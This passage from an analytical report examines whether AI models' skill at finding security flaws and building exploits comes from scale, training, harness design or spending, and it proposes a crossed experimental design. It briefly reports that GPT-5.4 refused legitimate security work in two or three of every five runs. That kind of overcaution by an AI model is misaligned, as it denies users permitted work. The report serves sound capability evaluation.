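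The best model in the study's first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in its last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much training compute, or 3.7 tenfold increases. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.79 gives 2.9, enough to raise a score of 30% to 89%, so compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. Shared techniques added 0.7 and company methods added 0.3, but the model terms subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

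This is the strongest quantitative evidence for scale, but it depends on using the same 0.79 for models of every size. The study's separate estimate for the 61 models from major developers that used the most compute is lower, with a tenfold increase in compute adding only 0.47 points. At that rate, 5,000 times as much compute would add 1.7 of the 2.5 points between the two models, or about two-thirds. Compute would still be the largest factor, but by a much smaller margin.

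The compute figures for the largest closed models are also uncertain because they are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier.

A bigger problem for the cyber dispute is that the study leaves out reasoning models, because it has no data on the compute they use when answering. Most of the current cyber leaders are reasoning models. When the researchers added ten early ones, including OpenAI's o1, progress at the frontier looked less dependent on scale. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, a reasoning model, used less training compute than the less capable GPT-4.5. That is also an outside estimate, but if it is right, OpenAI advanced the frontier with a smaller training run.

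The study doesn't cover cyber tasks. Its closest test is MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers, like exploits, are easy to check. Compute was the main factor there too, but technique mattered more than it did on MMLU-Pro. Improvements in shared techniques over the study period were equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. If cyber skill behaves like mathematics, a developer that concentrates on cyber tasks could improve a good deal without a larger model.

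Below the frontier, compute predicts performance much less well. Across all 809 models, it explains 32% of the differences in score, and 47% is not explained by compute, date or developer. Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed only about a fortieth as much compute as those at the 10th percentile to reach the same performance. Someone choosing between cheap models for security work would therefore learn little from their parameter counts.

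### Three models of about the same size

The Conduit study shows how wide these differences can be on security work. It includes three open-weight models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, all run in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. The table shows averages over two runs. The cost per run is calculated from the cost per flaw that Galea Curmi and Wilde report.

| Model | Confirmed security flaws | Critical or high severity | Ordinary bugs | False-report rate (security) | Cost per run |
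|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 96.0 | 49.5 | 101.0 | 8.8% | about $36 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 20.7% | about $13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 20.8% | about $0.20 |

Qwen's lead over the slightly larger Gemma is even wider for ordinary programming bugs than for security flaws. Results vary between runs, but far too little to explain this lead, so parameter count can't be the main cause of the differences between these three models.

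That doesn't rule out scale in the wider sense. Alibaba may have trained Qwen on far more tokens than Google used for Gemma, and the extra compute would count as scale even though the models are about the same size. The three models may also differ in active parameters. To credit the training recipe, we would need to know that the models used similar training compute, which the study doesn't report.

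Qwen's advantage also comes partly from run-time resources. The last column shows that a Qwen run cost well over a hundred times as much as a Gemma run. Token prices explain some of that gap, but they shouldn't differ that much between two models of similar size, so Qwen must have done far more work on the same files. Still, Gemma stopped sooner with the same harness and files, and a model learns in training how long to keep investigating.

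Successive versions of a model also suggest that training matters. The Conduit study tested two releases of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 23 April and 13 August. The April release confirmed 69 security flaws per run and the August release 50, but the false-report rate fell from 26.3% to 5.5%, or from about 25 false reports per run to about three. If the two releases have the same number of parameters, as the shared name suggests, further training made the model much more cautious about what it reported. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much work it takes to check a report.

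Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), from the one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, and the April version was much stronger. The April version succeeded against AISI's simulated industrial plant in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the version that AISI tested first had failed. Anthropic was using the first early version internally on 24 February, only six weeks before the announcement.

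Checkpoints from one training process normally have the same number of parameters. If the two versions here did, the improvement between them came from more training, not size. That could mean better methods, more compute or both. But size may have contributed to the performance of the early version, which was already about as good as OpenAI's best model at the time.

A very large model can still be bad at building exploits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, so that many parameters aren't enough on their own. Size may still matter, because Mythos Preview may be even larger.

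Apart from the Mythos Preview checkpoints, these same-size comparisons come from source code audits, where cheap models already do well. Nobody seems to have compared models known to be the same size on a hard exploit benchmark, where frontier models have their largest lead.

### Training a model for security

A cleaner way to measure the effect of training is to train a copy of a model on security tasks and compare it with the original. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) did this with Qwen3 14B, using synthetic records of models working through hacking puzzles. On NYU CTF Bench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, the original model solved 2.0% with one attempt per puzzle and the trained copy solved 7.7%. With two attempts, the scores were 3.0% and 9.6%, and the trained copy stayed ahead at up to five attempts.

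The original and the trained copy are the same size, so the whole gain comes from training. The trained copy also did better with one attempt than the original did with two, so a second attempt didn't make up for the lack of training. But the trained copy still failed on more than nine in ten puzzles, and this result gives no evidence that training can bring a 14-billion-parameter model up to frontier level.

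Other developers make the same claim for models built for narrower tasks, such as IBM's CyberPal 2.0, which has up to 20 billion parameters, and VulnLLM-R, a small reasoning model specialised in detecting vulnerabilities. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, that security needs its own foundation models. They work for SuperIntel, which has built two such models by further training an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters. The "defence" model was trained to be cautious about reporting flaws, and the "attack" model to carry out authorised attacks.

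Their test of the defence model uses 150 functions in C, Java and Python from VulnLLM-R's public test data. A model has to classify each function as vulnerable or safe and identify the type of any flaw. The defence model got an F1 score of 0.873, compared with 0.833 for OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best of six frontier models. The defence model wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe functions, while the frontier models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46%.

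The published rates imply that 78 of the functions were vulnerable and 72 were safe. The defence model found 66 of the flaws and raised seven false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 72 flaws but raised 31 false alarms. Much of the defence model's advantage over Sonnet therefore comes from how its developers chose to balance missed flaws against false alarms. It made between five and nine fewer mistakes than Codex 5.3 on the 150 functions, a difference that could be luck.

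*Cyber-Zero* compared its trained models with the originals, but this study leaves out the original 80-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell how much the security training added. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered its score. The task is again to judge an isolated function, a step that small models had already done well in Fort's tests.

Dahiya and colleagues also attacked five web applications containing 118 known flaws. Frontier models found 4% to 8% of them with a simple prompt, and 10% to 19% with professional testing tools. Agents that followed a written testing procedure for each type of flaw detected more than half of the flaws of each type. They conclude that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever". That may be right for these applications, but the methodology is in the harness, and the same agents also ran on Claude and Gemini. The result therefore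 supports better system design but provides little evidence about specialised models.

Specialised training may also change how often a model refuses tasks. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. A model that never refuses will score higher on such tests even if it is no more skilled at security. Comparing a specialised model with a general one that has its safeguards on therefore makes the specialised model's technical advantage look larger than it is.

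### Small models with large teachers

Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, makes good results from small models harder to interpret. A distilled model's success shows that the larger model isn't needed when the system runs, but it may still have been needed for training.

Compute figures can hide a small model's dependence on a larger one. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Their earliest example is Google's Flan UL2 and their most efficient is Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original, and the compute figure appears to cover only this last stage. The researchers count a good teacher model as part of a company's technique, which is reasonable for estimating how much compute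 the next small model will need but misleading for judging whether anyone could have reached that score without a large training run.

*Cyber-Zero* has the same problem. Its 14-billion-parameter model learned from synthetic records that language models had written, so some of the skill it gained may have come from a stronger model.

A defender deciding what to buy doesn't need to know where a small model's skill came from, as long as it finds the flaw. But the source matters a great deal to a government deciding whether limits on large training runs would slow the spread of cyber skills. If small models depend on large teachers, holding back the most capable models also holds back their students, at least until another company trains a comparable teacher. Open-weight models lag the leaders by only a short time, but that doesn't show whether they depend on them, since they could be copying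 the leaders or making the same discoveries a few months later.

It isn't clear how much skill a model keeps through distillation. In the ZeroFalse tests, the model distilled from DeepSeek R1 kept most of its teacher's ability to spot false alarms, but the distilled Qwen 3.5 that Provos tried couldn't run his multi-step workflow at all. Short judgements may be easier to distil into a small model than long operations, but these are only two cases, with different models and tasks.

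Mythos Preview's training data included text from other models, and Anthropic doesn't say which ones or how much they contributed. Some of the apparent benefit of its large size could therefore come from training on the output of earlier, possibly smaller models.

### Does the architecture matter?

Architecture could also affect how well a model does cyber work. A mixture-of-experts model can store a lot of knowledge with relatively little computation per token, which might help it recognise many types of flaw. A dense model of the same total size does more computation per token, which might help with the exact reasoning that an exploit requires. The way a model handles long texts might affect whether it can still use what it learned a hundred steps earlier.

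To test any of these, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in architecture, using the same data, compute and reinforcement learning, and run both on the same cyber tasks. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Conduit study instead compare finished products, whose makers changed the architecture, data and training recipe together. A laboratory may have run such a test internally, but there doesn't seem to be a public one for cyber tasks.

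The closest comparison is between the two Qwen3.6 models in the EvoHunt experiment. The dense model has fewer total parameters than the mixture-of-experts model but found more of the target flaws, with or without a playbook.

This is further evidence that total parameter count is a poor guide. It may also mean that active parameters matter more for this kind of work. But the dense model does about nine times as much computation per token, so its advantage could come from that rather than from its architecture. A fairer test would compare it with a mixture-of-experts model that has about 27 billion active parameters, or give the model with fewer active parameters enough extra runs to make up the difference in computation.

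## What experiment would separate scale, design and resources?

Comparing more released products is unlikely to settle the dispute, because scale, design and resources tend to change together. If a new model has had more and better training, runs in an improved harness and has a bigger budget, any of these changes could explain its higher score.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points out that EVMBench, a benchmark for smart-contract security, generally runs each model in its own vendor's harness, with only GPT-5.2 tested in a different one. That single comparison can't show how much of the other models' scores comes from their harnesses. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge the same weakness in their comparison of 24 systems on Conduit.

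### Every model in every harness

The remedy is a crossed design, with every model run in every harness at every budget, on the same tasks. Four models, three harnesses and three budgets make 36 combinations. Each harness runs the same models, so better models can't explain why one harness has a higher average.

The main effect of a harness is the average change it causes in score across all the models and budgets. The harness and the model interact if that change is larger for some models than for others. On Conduit, replacing the minimal prompt with the engineered one raised GLM-5.1's yield by 41.0 flaws per run and GPT-5.5's by 6.5. For these two models, the prompt's main effect is the average of the two gains, 23.75 flaws per run, and the interaction is the difference between them, 34.5.

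A small main effect can hide large effects in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 results from tests of how safely models behave. The harness's main effect explained only 0.5% of the variation, but for one model on one benchmark the harness changed the score by as much as 47.5 percentage points.

A medical study shows what a crossed design looks like in practice. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, which makes 8,025 runs. They split the scores into five parts:

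score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from the model and from run-to-run variation. No harness was best for every model and task.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that among frontier models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the standard harness.

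These findings don't conflict, because how much the model seems to matter depends largely on which models are tested. If the models are nearly equal, differences between them can explain little of the variation in results, and adding one weak model would make them explain much more. A test of AISLE's claim therefore has to include both small models and frontier ones.

Averages can mislead when some combinations of model and harness are untested. In SWE-Test, Shi, Lin and colleagues tested 15 of the 35 possible combinations of seven models and five harnesses. The average pass rate with the checker was 36.4% in Claude Code and 7.2% in Terminus 2, but two models never ran in Terminus 2. For the five that ran in both, the Claude Code average was 33.0%. Researchers can leave some combinations out if the rest overlap enough, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that estimates for the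 less connected harnesses then rely more on statistical assumptions.

### How much of the gap belongs to the model?

A crossed design also lets us divide the gap between two systems into parts, as in a small example from Conduit's October 2026 results. Gemma 4 31B found 13.0 flaws per run with the minimal prompt and 21.0 with the engineered one, while GPT-5.5 found 80.0 and 86.5. The gap between Gemma with the minimal prompt and GPT-5.5 with the engineered prompt is 73.5 flaws per run.

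The model's share of this gain depends on which change we make first. If we replace Gemma with GPT-5.5 and then improve the prompt, the model adds 67.0 flaws and the prompt adds 6.5. If we improve the prompt first, the prompt adds 8.0 and the model adds 65.5. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order:

model's contribution = (67.0 + 65.5) / 2 = 66.25

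prompt's contribution = (6.5 + 8.0) / 2 = 7.25

The model therefore gets 90% of the credit. Researchers have divided the credit for AI progress in the same way. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes 70.6% of the improvement between two image-recognition models, AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, to better algorithms and 29.3% to more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the method to pairs of language models.

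The order matters much more if we start from GLM-5.1, which found 30.5 flaws with the minimal prompt and 71.5 with the engineered one. Replacing the model before the prompt accounts for 49.5 of the 56.0-flaw gap, but replacing it after the prompt accounts for only 15.0. The average is 32.25, or 58% of the gap. The table also shows the result for Composer-2.5.

| Starting model, with minimal prompt | Gap to GPT-5.5 with engineered prompt | Credited to the model | Credited to the prompt | Model's share |
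|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 66.25 | 7.25 | 90% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 32.25 | 23.75 | 58% |
| Composer-2.5 | 14.0 | 1.25 | 12.75 | 9% |

The endpoint is the same in all three rows, yet the model's share ranges from 9% to 90%. GLM-5.1 gains so much from the better prompt that the prompt accounts for a large part of the improvement. Composer finds almost as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and more with the engineered one, so replacing it achieves very little. Someone could therefore choose Gemma for the comparison to show that the model matters most, or Composer to show the opposite. The model's share depends on which two systems are compared and on which task, so no single figure applies in general.

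Shares calculated from small gaps are also unstable. If we calculate the model's share separately for each of the study's two runs, we get 56% and 59% for GLM-5.1, but 35% and −32% for Composer. The negative share means that, in the second run, replacing Composer with GPT-5.5 led to fewer flaws being found on average.

The split between model and harness also depends on the assumptions behind it, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes. For example, the variance method in *MedicalHarness* would attribute 99% of the variation among the four Gemma and GPT-5.5 figures to the model, compared with 90% under the Shapley method. The variance method squares the differences, which increases the larger cause's share.

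### Why unequal spending spoils the calculation

Even for one pair, these shares don't separate the effects of the model and prompt from the effect of resources. The engineered prompt made GLM-5.1's runs about five times as expensive, so the prompt's share may partly reflect higher spending. With the minimal prompt, a GPT-5.5 run cost about 800 times as much as a Gemma run, so the model's share includes anything Gemma could have found with more runs. It also includes any benefit GPT-5.5 got from its fuller harness.

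To separate these effects, researchers have to treat the budget as a third factor. Two models, two prompts and two budgets make eight combinations, and the Conduit experiment covers only four of them. The Shapley method averages each factor's effect over the six orders in which the three factors can be changed. Adding the harness as a fourth factor makes 16 combinations and 24 orders.

The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, but testing them all is manageable when runs are cheap. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five harness components, using a small model on a question-answering task. A formula that added up the components' separate effects predicted the results better than one that also allowed for interactions between pairs. If security harnesses behaved the same way, researchers could skip many combinations of harness components.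 They still couldn't safely skip combinations of models and prompts, because GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 responded so differently to the same prompt.

### Separating size from training

Testing each finished model with each harness can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but it can't show why one model is better than another. A developer has to train models specifically for the experiment to find that out.

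One option is to train a family of models that share the same architecture, data and reinforcement learning and differ only in size. If the larger ones do better on cyber tasks, the improvement comes from scale. A larger model also takes more compute to train on the same data, so a developer could train another small model on more tokens until its total compute matches that of a large one. Comparing those two would show whether parameter count matters apart from compute.

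A developer can also keep model size fixed and vary the training, by copying one pre-trained model and giving each copy different further training, such as general programming tasks, security tasks or longer reinforcement learning. This costs less than training models of several sizes because the copies share their pre-training. *Cyber-Zero* did this on a small scale when it compared Qwen3 14B with a copy trained on hacking puzzles.

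Ideally, a developer would combine the two experiments, because a recipe may work better at one size than at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88% of the 2017–2023 efficiency gains it measured in language-model training came from two innovations, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but it suggests that the benefit of both innovations depends on scale. A recipe that does little for a 3-billion-parameter model might therefore do much more for one with 300 billion. Testing three recipes at each of three sizes would take nine models, enough to reveal such an effect.

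Some public model families come close to the same-recipe design. EleutherAI's Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on the same data in the same order, but they date from 2023 and are too weak for long security tasks. The research institute Ai2 has published the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. However, the larger OLMo 2 models trained on more tokens.

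OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are more useful for security work. The larger one found more flaws in HoF-Bench, but two models are too few to show a trend, and OpenAI hasn't published their training data. The larger model has more than five times as many total parameters but only about 40% more active ones, so the pair is a poor test of how computation per token affects the results. No model in these families is known to build difficult exploits.

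Only the frontier laboratories can run that part of the experiment now. They may already have smaller models and saved checkpoints from the same training process. They would have to disclose each model's total and active parameters, training tokens and compute, including the compute used in reinforcement learning. They would also have to disclose how much security material the training contained, which harnesses the model was trained in, and whether it was trained on a larger model's outputs, since distillation can give a small model some of the benefits of scale. A laboratory that didn't want to publish exact figures could give ratios, such as one model having three times the training compute of another, or show the figures privately to an evaluator such as AISI.

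### Controls

Equal budgets prevent a system from winning just by using more resources, but researchers have to choose which resource to equalise. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley limited the number of turns. They argued that a money limit penalises models with high prices, while a time limit penalises models with slow providers. But the amount that models wrote per turn varied about threefold, so the turn limit still let some models do more work than others. Time limits don't equalise work either. With one hour per task in *MedicalHarness*, Gemma 4 26B used an average of 60,000 tokens on clinical calculations in the Codex harness and 520,000 in the OpenClaw harness, for almost the same score.

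The budget per task can reverse the ranking of two models. Shi, Rheem and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more CyberGym-E2E tasks than Opus 4.5 with $2 per task (5.5% versus 2.0%), but Opus 4.5 was well ahead with $10. On the expanded benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% with the $10 limit and 62.6% without it. GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% with the limit, so Opus 4.6 looks far behind with the limit and almost level without it, although GPT-5.4 might also have improved with a larger budget.

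A good study would compare models at several budgets, first with equal tokens and then with equal spending. The first comparison shows what models can do with the same amount of text, and the second shows what a buyer gets for the same money. AISI plans to check whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows, so that evaluators don't mistake a tight budget for a lack of ability.

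Giving a system graded hints would show how much its success depends on the researcher's help. Each flaw would appear in several versions of the task, starting with the whole codebase and then narrowing to the relevant part of the program, file and function. The easiest version would add a hint about what is wrong. CyberGym-E2E tests two levels of help. When given an input that crashed the program, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% of the flaws and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 83.0%. When they had to find a flaw and build the input themselves, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43.8%. Removing the help widened the gap between them from 4 percentage points to 22.

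Pairing each vulnerable program with a patched twin prevents a system from scoring well by flagging everything. The system gets credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and doesn't flag the patched one. Fort's runs on the FreeBSD function had perfect sensitivity but would score 33% on this measure, and random guessing would score 25%. *MetaVul* (2026) uses pairwise accuracy to choose between harnesses for detecting flaws. But half the programs in a twin test are vulnerable, so the results can't be used to predict how many false alarms a system would raise in a real codebase, where flaws are much rarer.

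Testing a model on flaws that were unknown at training time prevents it from remembering the answers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* uses attacks that happened after mid-February 2026, by which time all of its models had finished training. SWE-Test avoids the problem by using tasks with no published answers.

A weaker check compares a model's scores on flaws from before and after its training cutoff. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 did about equally well on both, while GPT-5.2 completed 21.7% of the older tasks and 13.0% of the newer ones. That drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.19), but a real effect of that size is still possible.

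Every model should also run in a neutral harness, in its vendor's own harness and in a specialist security system. The difference between a model's results in the neutral harness and in its vendor's would show how much it depends on the software it trained with. The specialist system is needed to test AISLE's claim. The most useful missing results are for a frontier model in AISLE's pipeline and for AISLE's small models in Anthropic's scaffold, with equal budgets. Each harness must stay fixed during the test, or its developers could adapt it to one model. *MetaVul* freezes its harnesses before trying them on unseen code and with a different model.

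Software should check the reports where possible, and human reviewers shouldn't know which system produced each one, so that they can't favour a particular company. AI judges might also favour their own company's models. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to reduce this bias. But the six models under test include Opus 4.8 itself and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. A judge from a company with no model in the test would be better. The study should also count refusals separately, so that caution isn't mistaken for a lack of skill.

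### How many runs would it take?

Repeated runs reduce the influence of luck, but detecting a modest difference takes more of them than most security studies have made. Suppose one system succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. On those terms, the number of independent runs for each system is:

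n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The answer is about 385 runs per system. If the rates are 10% and 20%, about 200 are enough. Large differences need far fewer runs, about 20 per system for rates of 30% and 70%. Mythos Preview's lead of 18 flaws to none at the top level of ExploitBench is about this large, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

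Giving both systems the same tasks reduces the number of runs, because only the tasks on which they disagree affect the comparison. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 70 tasks, with the same model in Claude Code and in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 31 and OpenCode solved 20. They disagreed on 23 tasks, or 33%, with 17 solved only in Claude Code and 6 only in OpenCode. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if the two harnesses were equally good. If two systems disagree equally often but differ by only 10 percentage points, the number of tasks needed is:

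n = 7.85 × (0.33 − 0.10²) / 0.10² ≈ 250

With only 70 tasks, the chance of detecting a 10-point difference would be about one in three.

Repeating tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Shi, Rheem and colleagues found that when a model failed a task once, it usually failed again unless it received feedback. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.6, three attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws would provide about as much information as 56 independent runs, rather than 123. Even unlimited attempts would provide only as much as about 68.

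Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. Testing whether a harness helps one model 10 points more than it helps another takes about four times as many runs as testing whether one harness is 10 points better than another. The first test compares four success rates instead of two, and each adds uncertainty.

A realistic study might run four models in three harnesses on 250 tasks, twice each, or 6,000 runs in total. The researchers could estimate results at smaller budgets from the records of the longest runs, although a model told it had a smaller budget might work differently. At $10 per run, the study would cost $60,000. Exploit building could cost far more. Mythos Preview averaged $204 per run on ExploitBench, and at that rate its 1,500 runs alone would cost about $306,000.

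Finding enough suitable flaws may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. OpenAI's test of recent V8 flaws includes only 20 of them. Researchers could therefore start by measuring the largest differences, such as those in exploit building, then use flaws in ordinary software, which are more plentiful, to measure smaller ones.

### Predictions to write down in advance

The researchers should publish their predictions before they see the results, so that neither side can reinterpret the outcome to suit its product. They should also analyse flaw-finding and exploit-building separately, because the main cause may differ between the two.

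The table shows what we would expect to see if one cause explained most of the frontier models' advantage. Scale and training lead to similar predictions except when the model changes, so the experiment needs specially trained models as well as finished products. A mixture of causes would produce results that match different rows in different columns.

| Main cause | Swap the model | Swap the harness | Raise the budget | Remove the hints |
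|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Larger models win within a same-recipe family, and models of equal scale score about the same | Scores change, but larger models stay ahead | Smaller models level off earlier | Smaller models lose more |
| Training recipe | Models of equal scale differ widely, and size adds little within a same-recipe family | Better-trained models stay ahead, but may lose part of their lead in unfamiliar harnesses | Less well-trained models level off earlier | Less well-trained models lose more, whatever their size |
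| Harness and playbook | Scores change little within the same good harness | Scores change a lot, and a small model in a specialist system matches a frontier model in a simple harness | Differences between harnesses remain at equal budgets | Simple harnesses lose more than specialist systems that narrow the search themselves |
| Run-time resources | Most of the gap disappears at equal budgets | Most of the gap disappears at equal budgets | Cheaper systems catch up after enough runs | Scores fall, but extra runs make up most of the loss |
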